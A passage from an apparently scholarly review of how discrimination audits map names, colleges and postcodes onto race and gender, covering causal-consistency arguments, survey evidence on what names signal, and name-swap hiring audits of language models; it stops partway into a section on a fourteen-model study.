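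In their example, someone who identified as a man changes their name from Andrew to Anne, adopts she/her pronouns, starts wearing skirts and make-up, and enrols at a women's college. This person has plausibly changed gender, although perhaps no single change would have been enough.

An audit changes only the name. To get from there to gender, Mossé and colleagues consider all the people who could have sent each résumé. Call the résumé headed Andrew Resume₁ and the one headed Anne Resume₂. Many different people fit each of them, since a résumé leaves out most of a person's life. Gen₁ is the most common gender among the people who fit Resume₁, and Gen₂ the most common among those who fit Resume₂. The audit then measures an effect of gender if

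P[callback | do(Gen₁)] − P[callback | do(Gen₂)] = P[callback | do(Resume₁)] − P[callback | do(Resume₂)]

The auditor observes the right-hand side of the equation, and the left-hand side is the claim about discrimination. The two sides are equal if both mappings are causally consistent. The audit mapping is consistent because the employer sees only the résumé. Mossé and colleagues leave open whether the gender mapping is consistent when only the name changes.

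In the step from résumé to gender, Resume₁ stands for men because most people who fit it are men. That would be equally true if names merely signalled gender, as Weinberger holds, so someone who shares that view could accept the equation almost unchanged. The theory of what gender consists in matters a great deal for answering the modularity objection, but much less in the audit itself.

### When a man and a woman share a résumé

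The exact version of the argument requires too much. Suppose that some man and some woman fit the same résumé, perhaps because he is one of the few men called Anne. The employer sees only the résumé, so the two have the same chance of a callback. If the gender mapping is exactly consistent, his chance equals that of men in general and hers equals that of women in general. Those two chances must then be equal, so gender has no effect. Under exact consistency, an audit can therefore find an effect of gender only if no two people of different genders ever fit the same résumé.

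Approximate consistency weakens this result but does not remove it. The man's chance now need only be within ε of the general figure for men, and the woman's within ε of the figure for women, so the effect of gender must be smaller than 2ε. Bertrand and Mullainathan found a gap of 3.2 percentage points between names. A gender effect of that size would require a tolerance of more than 1.6 points, which would allow the mapping to be wrong about individual applicants by more than half the effect the audit is meant to measure.

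As an alternative to the head count, Mossé and colleagues mention mapping each résumé to a mixture of genders in proportion to the people who fit it. This describes the two groups more accurately, but the man and the woman with the same résumé still get the same answer from the employer.

A cleaner fix is to build the mapping only from cues available to the decision-maker, which for a language model are the cues in the prompt. If the auditor's rule gives every prompt exactly one value, such as "presented as a woman", the problem of a prompt having two values cannot arise. But the value then describes the document, so the auditor can say how the model treats applications presented as women's, and needs a further argument to draw conclusions about the women who will actually apply.

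### Anne for Andrew, Barnard for Columbia

Different ways of changing gender may have different effects, as Tolbert suspected for race. Mossé and colleagues compare changing the name from Anne to Andrew with changing the college from Barnard, a women's college in New York, to Columbia, the university it belongs to.

In an invented example, changing the name raises the chance of a callback by 4 points and changing the college raises it by 1. The effect of gender could be reported as the ordinary average, 2.5 points, or the maximum, 4. Mossé and colleagues also suggest the geometric mean, the square root of the two effects multiplied together, which is 2. All three figures are arithmetically correct, but choosing one to represent discrimination is a value judgement, because the choice determines how much each person's experience counts.

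The objection to averages comes from the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, whose 1989 critique of causal definitions of discrimination in American law is a founding text of intersectional theory. Mossé and colleagues read her as saying that understanding discrimination against women requires looking at especially marginalised women, in particular Black women, rather than at women on average. Taking the maximum of the effects is consistent with this, but taking their geometric mean is not, because it is never larger than the ordinary average and is zero if any cue has no effect. The geometric mean might work better on the callback rates themselves, where it gives extra weight to the lowest.

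The college example has a further difficulty that no formula for combining effects can fix. An employer may prefer Columbia graduates for reasons unrelated to gender, such as loyalty to a college the employer also attended. Mossé and colleagues hold that gender causes an outcome if changing gender, by changing the features that make it up, changes the outcome. If college is one of those features, this definition alone would count the result of the employer's loyalty as an effect of gender. An auditor needs some other reason to set aside the comparison between colleges.

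Choosing the distance measure and the tolerance ε also takes judgement. An auditor who wants few categories, or a theory of gender that works in hiring, lending and medicine, must accept a looser fit than one who studies a single employer. Mossé and colleagues think a broad social explanation may reasonably meet a lower standard than a local one. This freedom is a risk in an audit, because someone who picks ε after seeing the results can make almost any mapping pass.

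### Whether the two groups are worth comparing

An audit must also compare groups that ought to receive the same treatment, a condition Mossé and colleagues call normative relevance. Even a perfectly consistent mapping would not show that an audit meets this condition. Changing Andrew to Anne on an engineer's résumé replaces a large group of men with a much smaller group of women, who may have little in common with most women. In 2020, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann criticized such interventions as "strange".

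Mossé and colleagues reply that an unusual group can still be the right one to study. Someone who believes that women who studied engineering should have the same job opportunities as men who did will want this comparison, even if few women studied engineering. That belief is a moral premise, and the audit is evidence of discrimination only to the extent that the premise is sound. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann asked for such a premise in 2024 when they called on researchers to say which comparisons are fair. Weinberger, who defends causal tests with a different argument, also holds that normative questions help settle what counts as a signal of race, so the two camps agree more on this point than their papers suggest.

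An audit that finds no discrimination relies more heavily on the premise. One unfair comparison is enough to show discrimination, but showing its absence requires equal treatment in every comparison that matters. An employer might treat Andrew and Anne alike when both studied engineering, yet favour the subjects and colleges that men more often choose. An auditor who changes only the name will miss this. Mossé and colleagues add practical reasons for caution from the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. A small study may miss a small gap that could still add up to a large disadvantage over a career, and an audit of callbacks cannot detect an employer who discriminates only at the interview.

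### Two actors in skirts

Mossé and colleagues use an imagined interview experiment to show why an auditor may keep part of the attribute fixed. Two trained actors, a man and a woman, attend interviews with identical résumés and give the same rehearsed answers. The experimenter must decide what they wear.

If everything has to fit into one causal model, the choice of clothes commits the experimenter to a theory of gender. Whatever the two actors have in common enters the model as a separate variable from gender, and modularity then requires that it not be part of gender. Suppose the experimenter wants to know how employers treat men who break the norms of dress, so she sends both actors in skirts. On the one-model view, she has assumed that clothes are separate from gender, but her experiment makes sense only because clothes are part of gender.

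With a mapping, an auditor can count clothes as part of gender and still hold them fixed. She gives both actors skirts to compare women in skirts with men in skirts. Mossé and colleagues conclude that an auditor can vary a feature as part of the attribute only if it belongs to the attribute, but need not vary every feature that does.

The mapping also limits how much an auditor can match. If the actors shared a name, a voice and a build as well as a wardrobe, they might no longer differ in gender under the experimenter's own mapping, and a comparison between them would not be about gender. A stated mapping shows when the auditor has removed the difference she meant to study, whereas in a single-model design every extra feature held constant looks like better control.

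However, dressing both actors in skirts does not give them the same social position, because employers expect women to wear skirts but not men. If employers reject only the man, the experimenter cannot tell whether they object to men or to men in skirts until she sends him back in a suit. If they then accept him, a mapping with only two values, man and woman, has grouped together applicants whom employers treat very differently. Mossé and colleagues suggest a gender variable with four values, which separates men and women who conform to the norms for their gender from those who do not and makes the mapping more consistent. They use this variable to describe the disagreement among the judges in *Bostock v. Clayton County*, the 2020 American case about a gay man's dismissal.

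An auditor can split categories too finely. If every combination of name, dress and college had its own value of gender, the mapping would be perfectly consistent because no two combinations would share a value, but the auditor could no longer use it to draw conclusions about women or men. A consistent mapping is useful only if its categories are broad enough to be recognisable as the ones that law or ethics protects.

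### The attribute and the norms that constitute it

A mapping separates discrimination by attribute from discrimination by the norms that constitute the attribute. Suppose we ask whether Oona's parents would let her watch *Game of Thrones* if she were an adult. We are keeping the mapping and changing the facts about Oona. If we ask instead whether they would let her watch it in a world where childhood meant something different, the facts about Oona stay the same, and we change the rule that determines what follows from her age or who counts as a child.

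A researcher can ask both questions about job applications too. Suppose an employer hires only mathematicians and treats men and women with the same degree alike. An audit that changes the name but keeps the degree fixed finds no discrimination by attribute. Women may still do worse, because gender norms steer them away from mathematics. To study that effect, a researcher would have to ask how the employer's rule would work in a society where mathematics was not a male subject, which changing the name on a résumé cannot show.

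The mapping does not answer the second kind of question, which Hu and Kohler-Hausmann favour, but it shows why their Berkeley admissions example and the résumé experiment can lead to different conclusions without contradicting each other. The Berkeley example concerns what the norms do to a whole population of applicants, while the résumé experiment concerns how a decision-maker responds to one application under fixed norms.

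Some important features of the norms may not fit into this kind of model at all. Mossé's *Research Statement* describes a follow-up paper that represents two such features with concrete examples. The first is that social categories depend on relations between people, such as one group's power over another, while causal models usually list the attributes of individuals. The second is that categories reinforce themselves over time. For example, the shortage of women in mathematics makes the subject look male, which keeps women away. Standard causal models do not allow a variable to be among its own causes. An audit of one decision at one moment can usually ignore this feedback loop, but a study of what produced the applicants' qualifications has to account for it.

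### From modularity to consistency

Mossé and colleagues acknowledge that the proposal leaves a difficulty. They write that the obstacle to modelling an audit is not modularity, but that "it could be a failure of causal consistency". A critic might say that this only renames the modularity problem, because the parts of gender are still too entangled, and too different from one another, for gender to have an effect of its own.

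The two complaints differ, though, because a failure of modularity is a matter of definition, while consistency is partly a matter of fact. No data could show whether saying hello loudly has an effect separate from saying hello. An auditor can check consistency by changing different cues, and a mapping may pass for one employer and fail for the next. The conclusion of the original argument was that a causal model could never express a claim of discrimination. A single mapping that is approximately consistent for one decision-maker would be enough to refute it.

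The proposal also limits what auditors can say. Because the high-level model contains gender, it must leave out every part of gender. If the college is one of those parts, "the effect of gender with the college held fixed" has no meaning in that model. The auditor must instead use the low-level model to compare two particular applications that share a college and differ in gender under the mapping. That comparison is valid, but it is one contrast among several, and calling it *the* effect of gender would require the consistency that is in doubt.

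An auditor can prove discrimination even when the mapping is inconsistent. For example, an employer who rejects women with children but treats all other women exactly like men is discriminating. No single figure describes this employer's treatment of women, so any mapping with one category for women will be badly inconsistent. But under the definition Mossé and colleagues give, one change of gender that changes the outcome is sufficient, and the comparison between mothers and fathers is clearly relevant. A single well-chosen comparison can therefore be enough to show that a decision-maker treated some women worse, though an auditor still needs consistency to generalise from one cue to the attribute or to report one number for it.

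In *Normative Facts and Causal Structure*, listed on PhilPeople, Hu rejects a more basic assumption behind this division of labour, arguing that causal relations involving race and sex depend in part on moral and political facts. Mossé and colleagues allow values to influence the choice of mapping, the combination of effects and the choice of groups. But an employer's callback rates for Resume₁ and Resume₂ do not depend on anyone's values, and people who disagree about everything else can check them. For audits, this seems the better way to separate facts from values, since both sides can then work from the same results.

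### Work on real data

It is still unknown whether anyone can find a consistent mapping for race or gender outside a philosopher's example. Mossé and colleagues write that current work in social science tests this on real datasets, and Mossé writes that social scientists now use the framework to test for discrimination. They may be referring to *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences* (2025) by Huang, Lu and Tolbert, who thank Eberhardt and Mossé for their comments. Huang, Lu and Tolbert describe the proposal as "empirically untested", and their own results leave it largely untested.

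Huang and colleagues use a method that works in the opposite direction. Instead of starting from a theory of gender and checking whether its categories have uniform effects, causal feature learning starts from effects and builds categories out of them. Two detailed descriptions x₁ and x₂ belong to the same category if

P(Y | do(x₁)) = P(Y | do(x₂))

where Y is the outcome. In practice, a neural network estimates how likely each outcome is for each person in the data, and a clustering algorithm then groups people with similar estimates. Huang and colleagues prove that the method extends to outcomes measured on a continuous scale, such as income. They also point out that the strict equation may produce useless categories, each with one member, if every description has its own distinctive effect.

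They tried the method on a randomised American job-training programme, using each person's age, years of education and whether they received the training. Most people under 20 fell into the same group whether or not they had been trained, which suggested that the training did little for the young. In a conventional regression, the training also had no clear effect on the earnings of participants of below-average age, and the estimated benefit was about $2,900 larger for those of above-average age.

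Another dataset came from an experiment in which 3,347 people received a free subscription to the *Washington Post*, one to the more conservative *Washington Times*, or neither. Gender went into the clusters along with age, voting record and party preference. A third dataset covered neighbourhoods that lenders had once marked as risky, and the shares of Black, white and Asian residents also went into the clusters. In both cases, the data already had a column for gender or race. Huang and colleagues did not construct either attribute from names, schools or clothes, and they did not test whether anyone discriminated.

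Their method does suggest how an auditor might test a mapping. The auditor could group cues by how they change a model's answers and then see whether the groups match the mapping. Categories built from effects are roughly consistent by design, but they may not correspond to gender or race. A stated mapping starts from a recognisable category, though its effects may be scattered. Such a test is easier with a language model than with survey data, because the auditor can set each cue directly instead of inferring its effect from who happened to have it.

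### Attributes made of one another

The mapping assumes that the parts of gender are simpler than gender. Some philosophers doubt this and think that gender, race and class may constitute one another, with no simpler features beneath them. Mossé and colleagues reply that a researcher can treat race as part of gender in one study and gender as part of race in another. They also doubt that their opponents want to rest their case on such general scepticism.

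The reply works as long as a study concerns one attribute. An auditor who wants to know how race and gender combine needs a high-level model that contains both, and if each is part of the other, that model breaks modularity again. The auditor could instead use a single variable with values such as "Black woman" and "white man". The model would then have no second attribute to overlap with the first, and it would fit Crenshaw's point that the treatment of Black women is not the treatment of women plus the treatment of Black people. However, the auditor could no longer separate the effects of race and gender.

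It is harmless by comparison when two attributes only share a cue. The name Lakisha suggests both a race and a gender, but an auditor who also has the names Jamal, Emily and Greg can produce every combination of the two. Race and gender therefore pass Woodward's test of independent fixability, even though the same name suggests both.

### A mapping that moves

The rule from cues to attributes can also change with the population. Boys' names become girls' names, and single-sex colleges begin to admit the other sex. The résumé equation uses the most common gender among the people who fit a résumé, so the same résumé can stand for men in one decade and women in another. A sudden influx of applications from people named Jamal in one city would produce the same kind of change faster.

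In an earlier version of their paper, Mossé and his co-authors answered this worry with a comparison to virtual memory. A program uses memory addresses that don't correspond to fixed places on the chip. The operating system assigns each item a physical location and moves items as other programs need room, but the program's view of memory is still a good abstraction. A mapping can therefore be legitimate even if it depends on circumstances.

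The comparison with an operating system shows that a rule can change over time and still be coherent. But nobody keeps an exact table for names, as an operating system does for where everything is, so an auditor has to estimate the rule from surveys or birth records, which describe a particular place and time. A stated mapping therefore needs a date and a population, and an auditor has to estimate it again after any policy large enough to change what a name or a college conveys.

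## Surveys and population records: what a name or a postcode conveys

Before auditors can state which cues indicate which race or sex, they have to find out what readers infer from each cue. Social scientists have gathered much of this evidence because they worried about their own experiments. A name chosen to convey race may also suggest that an applicant is poor, old or foreign, and any of these could explain a rejection.

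### Information equivalence

Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, gave this worry a precise form. Suppose an experimenter shows each reader i one of two versions of a text, Z_i = 1 or Z_i = 0. The change of version should alter D, the reader's belief about the intended attribute. It should not alter B, the reader's beliefs about other relevant features of the case. Information equivalence is the condition that

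B_i(Z_i = 1) = B_i(Z_i = 0) for every reader i

If the condition fails, the difference in responses mixes the effect of D with the effect of B. Randomly assigning the versions does not help, because it only makes the two groups of readers alike before they read.

Dafoe and colleagues tested the condition on 3,080 Americans, who read about a country developing nuclear weapons and said whether they supported attacking it. Some read that the country was a democracy, others that it was not. The researchers then asked about ten other features that its present form of government could hardly have changed, such as its region, religion and wealth ten years earlier. In the simplest version of the experiment, the two groups gave different answers about all ten. Readers of the "democracy" version were more likely to imagine a rich, white, Christian country, a sensible guess given what real democracies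 are like.

Asking readers to treat the case as abstract made no difference. Adding details about trade, alliances and military strength reduced the differences on those points and closely related ones, but not on religion or wealth. A story in which chance decides the form of government worked best. In the story, a gunman shoots the president of a fragile democracy, which continues if he survives and falls to the army if he dies.

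Dafoe and colleagues could not think of a similar story for race, largely because "race is not a clearly defined manipulable trait", so they added details instead. They repeated an earlier experiment in which readers judge a welfare applicant with a name such as Emily or Latoya. When the description included a line rating the applicant's quality as a worker, readers' beliefs about her work history and criminal record differed less between the names. Their beliefs about whether she had grown up poor and whether she would soon have another child still differed by name.

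The experimenter faces the same isolation problem here, but with the reader's beliefs instead of the applicant's race. To apply the equation, the experimenter must first sort beliefs into D and B. This is easy for countries, because a country's continent does not depend on its government. For race, the sorting depends on the question Hu and Kohler-Hausmann raised about perception. If believing that Latoya grew up poor is part of perceiving her as Black, that belief belongs in D and the experimenter has nothing to correct.

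### Names that sound Black and names that sound poor

Gaddis (2017), in *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, measured how the race people infer from a name varies with the class of the families who choose it. He took 200 first names from New York State birth records for 1994 to 2012, which give the mother's race and education. For both DaQuan and Jabari, for example, about 92 per cent of the mothers were Black, but only 12.8 per cent of the mothers who chose DaQuan had any college education, against 56.8 per cent of those who chose Jabari. Gaddis then showed 7,881 Americans 20 first names each, some with surnames, and asked them to type the race they associated with each name.

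Respondents answered "Black" 91.8 per cent of the time for the quarter of Black names given by the least educated mothers, and 59.5 per cent of the time for the quarter given by the most educated. White names showed a weaker pattern in the other direction, with recognition rising from 64.0 per cent in the lowest quarter to 75.7 per cent in the highest. The differences remained when Gaddis adjusted for how many of the mothers who chose each name were Black or white.

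An auditor who overlooks this can easily mistake poor recognition for an effect of class. If employers ignored class but called back anyone they took to be Black 10 percentage points less often, a name that 91.8 per cent of them read as Black would lower callbacks by about 9 points, and one that 59.5 per cent read as Black would lower them by about 6. The auditor might conclude that employers treat middle-class Black applicants better, when the difference arises because fewer employers realised those applicants were Black.

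Gaddis thinks something like this may explain why three 2016 audits of how employers treat Black and white applicants with for-profit college degrees disagreed. The audit that found no racial discrimination used Black surnames after generic or white first names to signal race. In Gaddis's survey, respondents still judged people with a white first name and a Black surname to be white 67.9 per cent of the time.

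Readers may also infer race from class. In Barlow and Lahey (2018), *Intersecting Perceptions of Racial Minority Status and Social Class*, student volunteers were four times as likely to call a white name Black if they thought the mother was uneducated. This correlation doesn't show which belief came first, but it makes it harder to treat perceived class as a simple consequence of perceived race. Perceived age is also correlated with perceived race. When Johfre tested 228 American names in 2020, most of them strongly signalled an age, and people were much more likely to read the older-sounding ones as white than as Black. Their age guesses matched the real average birth years poorly, so birth records can't replace asking people what age a name suggests.

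*Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class* (Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues, 2022) provides the largest body of evidence on class, combining five surveys with 11,530 respondents and 1,000 full names. Respondents expected people with white and Asian names to have the most education and income, followed by people with Black names and then those with Hispanic names. One survey also stated each person's education. Respondents still placed people with Black names in a lower class than people with white names when both had a high-school diploma or both had a state university degree. The gap was much smaller, but did not close, when both had degrees from elite private universities in the Ivy League.

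### Whether the extra signals change behaviour

People who associate a name with poverty when asked in a survey may not think of poverty when answering an email from someone with that name. Landgrave and Weller (2021), in *Do Name-Based Treatments Violate Information Equivalence?*, therefore compared ratings of names with replies to emails sent under those names. In October 2018 they emailed 4,460 American state legislators, posing as college students who wanted to register to vote. They used twelve names, four each for white, Black and Hispanic senders. Online workers rated each name about 65 times.

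The raters mostly recognised the intended race, but the names also suggested differences in class and citizenship. Twelve per cent of raters thought Ethan Miller was working-class, while 45 per cent thought Jamal Gaines was. Landgrave and Weller had paired Hispanic surnames with English first names because they feared that Spanish first names would suggest a migrant who could not vote. The ratings supported this concern, since changing Joe to Jose raised the share of raters who thought the person was a non-citizen by 19 percentage points.

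The researchers estimated that legislators' reply rates fell by 2.9 percentage points for every 10-point increase in the share of raters who called a name working-class. That implies a gap in reply rates of nearly 10 points between Ethan Miller and Jamal Gaines. When the regression included class and the other ratings, whether a name sounded Black made no detectable difference, but names that sounded Hispanic still received fewer replies.

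Twelve names are too few to provide strong evidence. The ratings vary only from name to name, so the effect of any other peculiarity of a name like Jamal Gaines could be mistaken for an effect of class. Crabtree and colleagues also cite two earlier papers that suggest people in such experiments do not respond to class signals in names. The email results show that class could account for some of the apparent racial discrimination, but they do not show how much.

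Adding a line about the sender's class to the email does not cleanly separate race from class. *Audit Experiments of Racial Discrimination and the Importance of Symmetry* points out that every recipient can see the sender's name in the inbox, but only those who open the email see the added line. This problem does not arise when an auditor gives a language model the whole application in one prompt.

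### Lists of tested names

Several groups have published their ratings of names so that others can choose names more carefully. *Validated names for experimental studies on race and ethnicity* (Crabtree, Kim and colleagues, 2023) provides 44,170 evaluations of 600 full names by 4,026 people, who judged the race, education, income and citizenship that a name suggested. The evaluations come from three of the five surveys in the 2022 paper, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

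Respondents did not all agree on even the most recognisable names. Thomas Wagner was read as white by 93.1 per cent, Wei Li as Asian by 91 per cent, Lakisha Jackson as Black by 89.1 per cent and Julio Perez as Hispanic by 87.5 per cent. These names also differed widely in perceived income, education and citizenship. The dataset's creators therefore advise against simply picking the most distinctive names to study race separately from those attributes. They also recommend using several names per group, since a result from one name may not hold for others.

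Elder and Hayes (2023), in *Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names*, published ratings of perceived race for 1,000 first names and ratings on 26 social and personal characteristics for 336 of them. These characteristic ratings varied widely even among names of the same race and gender. A mapping that treats all distinctively Black female names as the same cue therefore groups names that readers perceive quite differently, which makes causal consistency less likely.

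A Black name that sounds middle-class is easier to match with a white one, but Gaddis's results suggest that readers are less likely to recognise it as Black. An auditor who removes the class difference may also weaken the racial signal, and should report how often readers recognised the intended race of the names in the matched set.

### Language models as readers

A list of names that works for people may not work for a language model, and some auditors have started asking the models the survey questions. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents discriminate, asked four models what race, gender, social status and familiarity each name suggested. All four gave the intended race every time, more agreement than any human survey has found. They disagreed on status, with one model reading 93 per cent of the Black-coded names as lower-status and another, Qwen, reading none of them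 that way. The human figure was 56 per cent. No model read a white-coded name as lower-status.

If these answers are a guide, the same pair of names can violate information equivalence for one model and satisfy it, at least with respect to class, for another. Auditors therefore need to check their names on each model they test, but not all do. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) used 36 names generated by ChatGPT and did not test how anyone perceived them, whereas *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) isolates gender with first names that suggest no particular class.

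Besides class, a name's popularity can also affect a model's choices. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) had six locally run models choose between two first names to fill a gap in a sentence. Across 300,000 responses, the models favoured names that were older, more popular, white and less stereotypically male. Gender had the largest influence and race the smallest. An auditor who replaces a common white name with a rare Black one is therefore also changing popularity, which influenced these models' choices more than race did.

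A model can still link race to class when the race is stated outright. In *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, gave a lower-class status to 12 per cent of the people described as Black, 4 per cent of those described as white and none in the other racial groups. Each group had around 50 answers, so the difference between the Black and white groups is about six answers against two, and its size is very uncertain.

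All these questions show what a model associates with a name when asked, but not whether the association affects its decisions. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) draws this distinction in its title. A model may link a surname to an elite university and still score an applicant with that surname like any other.

### Surname and address

A postcode suggests a race because different groups tend to live in different places, and population records show how strong the connection is. The standard method in the United States, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), combines a person's surname and address into a probability for each racial group. Researchers use it to estimate racial gaps in records that do not include race. For a group r, a surname s and an area g, Bayes' rule gives

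P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σ_r′ [P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)]

P(r | s) is the share of people with the surname who belong to the group. P(g | r) is the share of the group's members who live in the area. Dividing by the sum over all groups makes the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose that the people with a certain surname are split evenly between groups A and B, and that an area is home to 0.3 per cent of all As and 0.1 per cent of all Bs. Then

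P(A | surname, area) = (0.5 × 0.003) / (0.5 × 0.003 + 0.5 × 0.001) = 0.75

Counting people gives the same answer. If 10,000 people in each group have the surname, about 30 of those As and 10 of those Bs live in the area, and 30 out of 40 is 0.75. Bs can still outnumber As in the area. If the country has 1 million As and 5 million Bs, the area has 3,000 As and 5,000 Bs. A resident with this surname is still probably an A, because the surname is five times as common among As.

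The calculation assumes that within each group, people with this surname live in the same places as everyone else. It also tends to go wrong for people who live where few others in their group do. If someone with the same surname lived in a wealthy area with 0.02 per cent of all As and 0.1 per cent of all Bs, the probability of A would drop to about 0.17. *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (Dasanaike, 2026) reports this pattern in real data, where BISG systematically misclassifies minorities in wealthier neighbourhoods as white. An auditor who picks the postcodes that most strongly indicate a minority is therefore likely to pick poorer ones, and to convey class along with race.

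Dasanaike compared BISG with language models on voters in Florida and North Carolina, who state their own race when they register. BISG was right for 68.2 per cent of them and the best language model for 84.7 per cent. These figures come from racially balanced samples and would be different in the general population. A similar test in *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) used samples of 10,000 voters with equal numbers of white, Black, Hispanic and Asian people. The models could have memorised the voter files, but in that second test their accuracy held up for people who had registered after the models' training ended.

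BISG also requires data on how common each name is in each group. For the United States, *Race and ethnicity data for first, middle, and surnames* covers 338,000 surnames and 136,000 first names, taken from the voter files of six Southern states. Such data rarely exist elsewhere. In *ℓBISG*, Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai (2026) instead use lists of names typical of each group, which a language model can write. They report accurate probabilities on American voter files, the 1900 US census and the Lebanese voter registry, but warn that the lists may contain unknown biases. For an audit, a list from a language model is better evidence of which names models associate with a group than of which names its members have.

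### Indicating an attribute and being part of it

In Dasanaike's study, the models' accuracy rose to 86.7 per cent when they also received facts such as party registration. Party registration helps to predict race in these states, but hardly anyone thinks it is part of what race is, and a voter who changes party does not change race. An attribute can also have parts that appear in no table of probabilities. For example, Mills listed awareness of one's ancestry among the criteria of race, but no voter file records it.

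A probability of 0.75 for a surname and an area gives the proportion of As among the people who fit that description, but not what makes them As, so it is not yet a stated mapping. Mossé and colleagues' résumé equation uses such proportions to determine which group a document stands for. An auditor could likewise count any combination of cues with a probability above 0.5 as A. That rule would be a stated mapping, but the auditor would have to defend the choice of cues and the cut-off on other grounds, since the same records would support many different rules.

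Matching names on class raises the same issue. Crabtree and colleagues (2022) leave open whether the class signal in names is a fault in the experiment or part of how racial discrimination works. They note that matching assumes that perceptions of race do not cause perceptions of class. If they do, matching removes the part of race's effect that comes through perceived class. If class is part of race, as some thick accounts of race hold, matching fails to isolate race because it holds part of race fixed. More surveys would not settle which account is right, because respondents who associate Latoya with poverty would give the same answers in either case.

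## Name-swapping experiments on language models

Most audits of language models signal race or sex with a name, as Bertrand and Mullainathan did, and leave the rest of the document unchanged. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, one of the best-documented of these audits, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) had models rate applicants for teaching posts in a Texas school district. They obtained 1,373 real applications through a public records request and used the 801 that included both a résumé and a video interview, which they transcribed. They made eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four races (Asian, Black, Hispanic and white) and two sexes. The model received the job requirements, the résumé and the transcript. It summarized the candidate and then gave ratings from 1 to 5, the last of them on whether to hire.

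### The mapping inside the audit

Swapping the name is harder in a real file than in an invented one, because a real file contains many other traces of the person who wrote it. In the supplemental material to the published paper, Gaebler and colleagues explain how they handled these traces.

| Treatment | Parts of the application |
|---|---|
| Changed to signal race and sex | First name and surname |
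| Changed to signal sex only | Titles and third-person pronouns |
| Drawn at random, whatever the race and sex | College, from three large and diverse Texas universities |
| Removed or masked | Contact details; other people's names; having a husband or wife; being a mother or father; mentions of race, ethnic background or appearance; places of jobs held during college |
| Left as in the real file | Work history and interview answers, apart from the edits above |

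Gaebler and colleagues in effect map cues to race and sex, though they do not say what either consists in. An application counts as a Black woman's if it carries one of twenty names, the title "Ms." and female pronouns, whatever else the file contains.

For practical reasons, they wanted a strong signal that nothing else in the file would contradict, so they took out colleges, which could reveal race or sex if the applicant had attended a historically Black university or a women's college. But names also reveal race, and they varied those. Treating the two differently needs a reason, which depends on what race is. If college is part of race, the audit compares Black and white applicants with the same kind of college, much as the experiment with two actors in skirts compares men and women in the same clothes. If college is an effect of race, drawing it at random blocks one of the ways race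 normally influences a rating. Both comparisons are legitimate, but they are narrower than a comparison of Black and white applicants in general.

The interview answers pose a bigger problem for the mapping. All eight versions keep the real applicant's words, so two carry a name of the applicant's own race and six carry a name of another. Of the 801 applicants, 45 per cent were Black. When a Black applicant's dialect comes through in the transcript, a "white" version pairs a white name with that dialect.

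To choose the names, Gaebler and colleagues sampled 100,000 from North Carolina's voter file, trained a statistical model to predict race and sex from a name, and kept the twenty with the highest predicted probability for each group. Crabtree and colleagues advise against this kind of selection because the names may also differ in class.

### What the models inferred, and how they rated

Gaebler and colleagues also ran a manipulation check, a test of whether changing a cue leads to the intended inference. They gave the models the altered files and asked only for the applicant's race and sex. In most cases the answers matched the intended ones more than 90 per cent of the time. The exceptions were Claude 2, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B, which sometimes refused or gave no usable answer.

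This check only partly tests information equivalence. It shows that the names changed the models' guesses about race, but not whether they also changed guesses about class or age. Even if a model can identify an applicant's race when asked, it may not use that information when rating the applicant.

Across the eight models in the 2024 version, female applications scored moderately higher than male ones, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applications generally scored moderately higher than white ones. Gaebler and colleagues later added three models. In the published version, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), they describe the models as slightly favouring women and non-white candidates. They suspect the cause is the later stage of training in which developers try to correct biases. Hiring rates differ by a few percentage points, and the gaps are largest for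 an employer who hires only candidates rated 5.

With GPT-3.5, the pattern held when Gaebler and colleagues reworded the prompt, left out the transcripts, added an instruction to follow federal anti-discrimination guidance, and replaced the racially diverse Texas district with a mostly white one in West Virginia. They also reanalysed the results with a separate effect for each name and found that these effects were small. This is evidence of causal consistency within the list, since it made little difference which of the twenty names stood for a group. The audit never used colleges or dialects as signals of race, so this evidence does not extend to them. Gaebler and colleagues acknowledge, in a passage that Mossé and colleagues quote, that it is hard to define a manipulation of perceived race alone.

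### Files without names

Employers who delete names may do little to reduce such gaps. When Gaebler and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the real applications with names, pronouns and other obvious signs of race and sex removed, the ratios between the groups' selection rates changed little.

Gaebler and colleagues then trained a classifier to predict race and sex from the text of the files. In the published version of this test, it did about as well on the redacted files as on the full ones. Redacted files may still reveal, for example, that an applicant held a job that mostly women do or speaks a dialect associated with one group. They conclude that language models can infer demographics from redacted files. Their test supports the slightly weaker conclusion that the files contain this information, because they trained the classifier on applicants whose race and sex they had already coded from the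 videos. The test does not show that a model uses the information when rating a teacher.

The result matters for name swaps because they hold an applicant's other features constant. Gaebler and colleagues imagine a screening program that removes names and pronouns before rating applicants. Swapping names cannot change its ratings, so it passes the audit, but it could still penalise applicants for other features associated with their race.

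### Fourteen models and a change of direction

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, compared fourteen models released over three years. They wrote four pairs of invented profiles for each of 6,006 real job postings, which gave 24,024 pairs per model. The two profiles in a pair had the same education, employment history, age and sex, and differed only in first name and surname. The names came from Bertrand and Mullainathan's lists and from a later field experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters. The model had to answer "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone interview.

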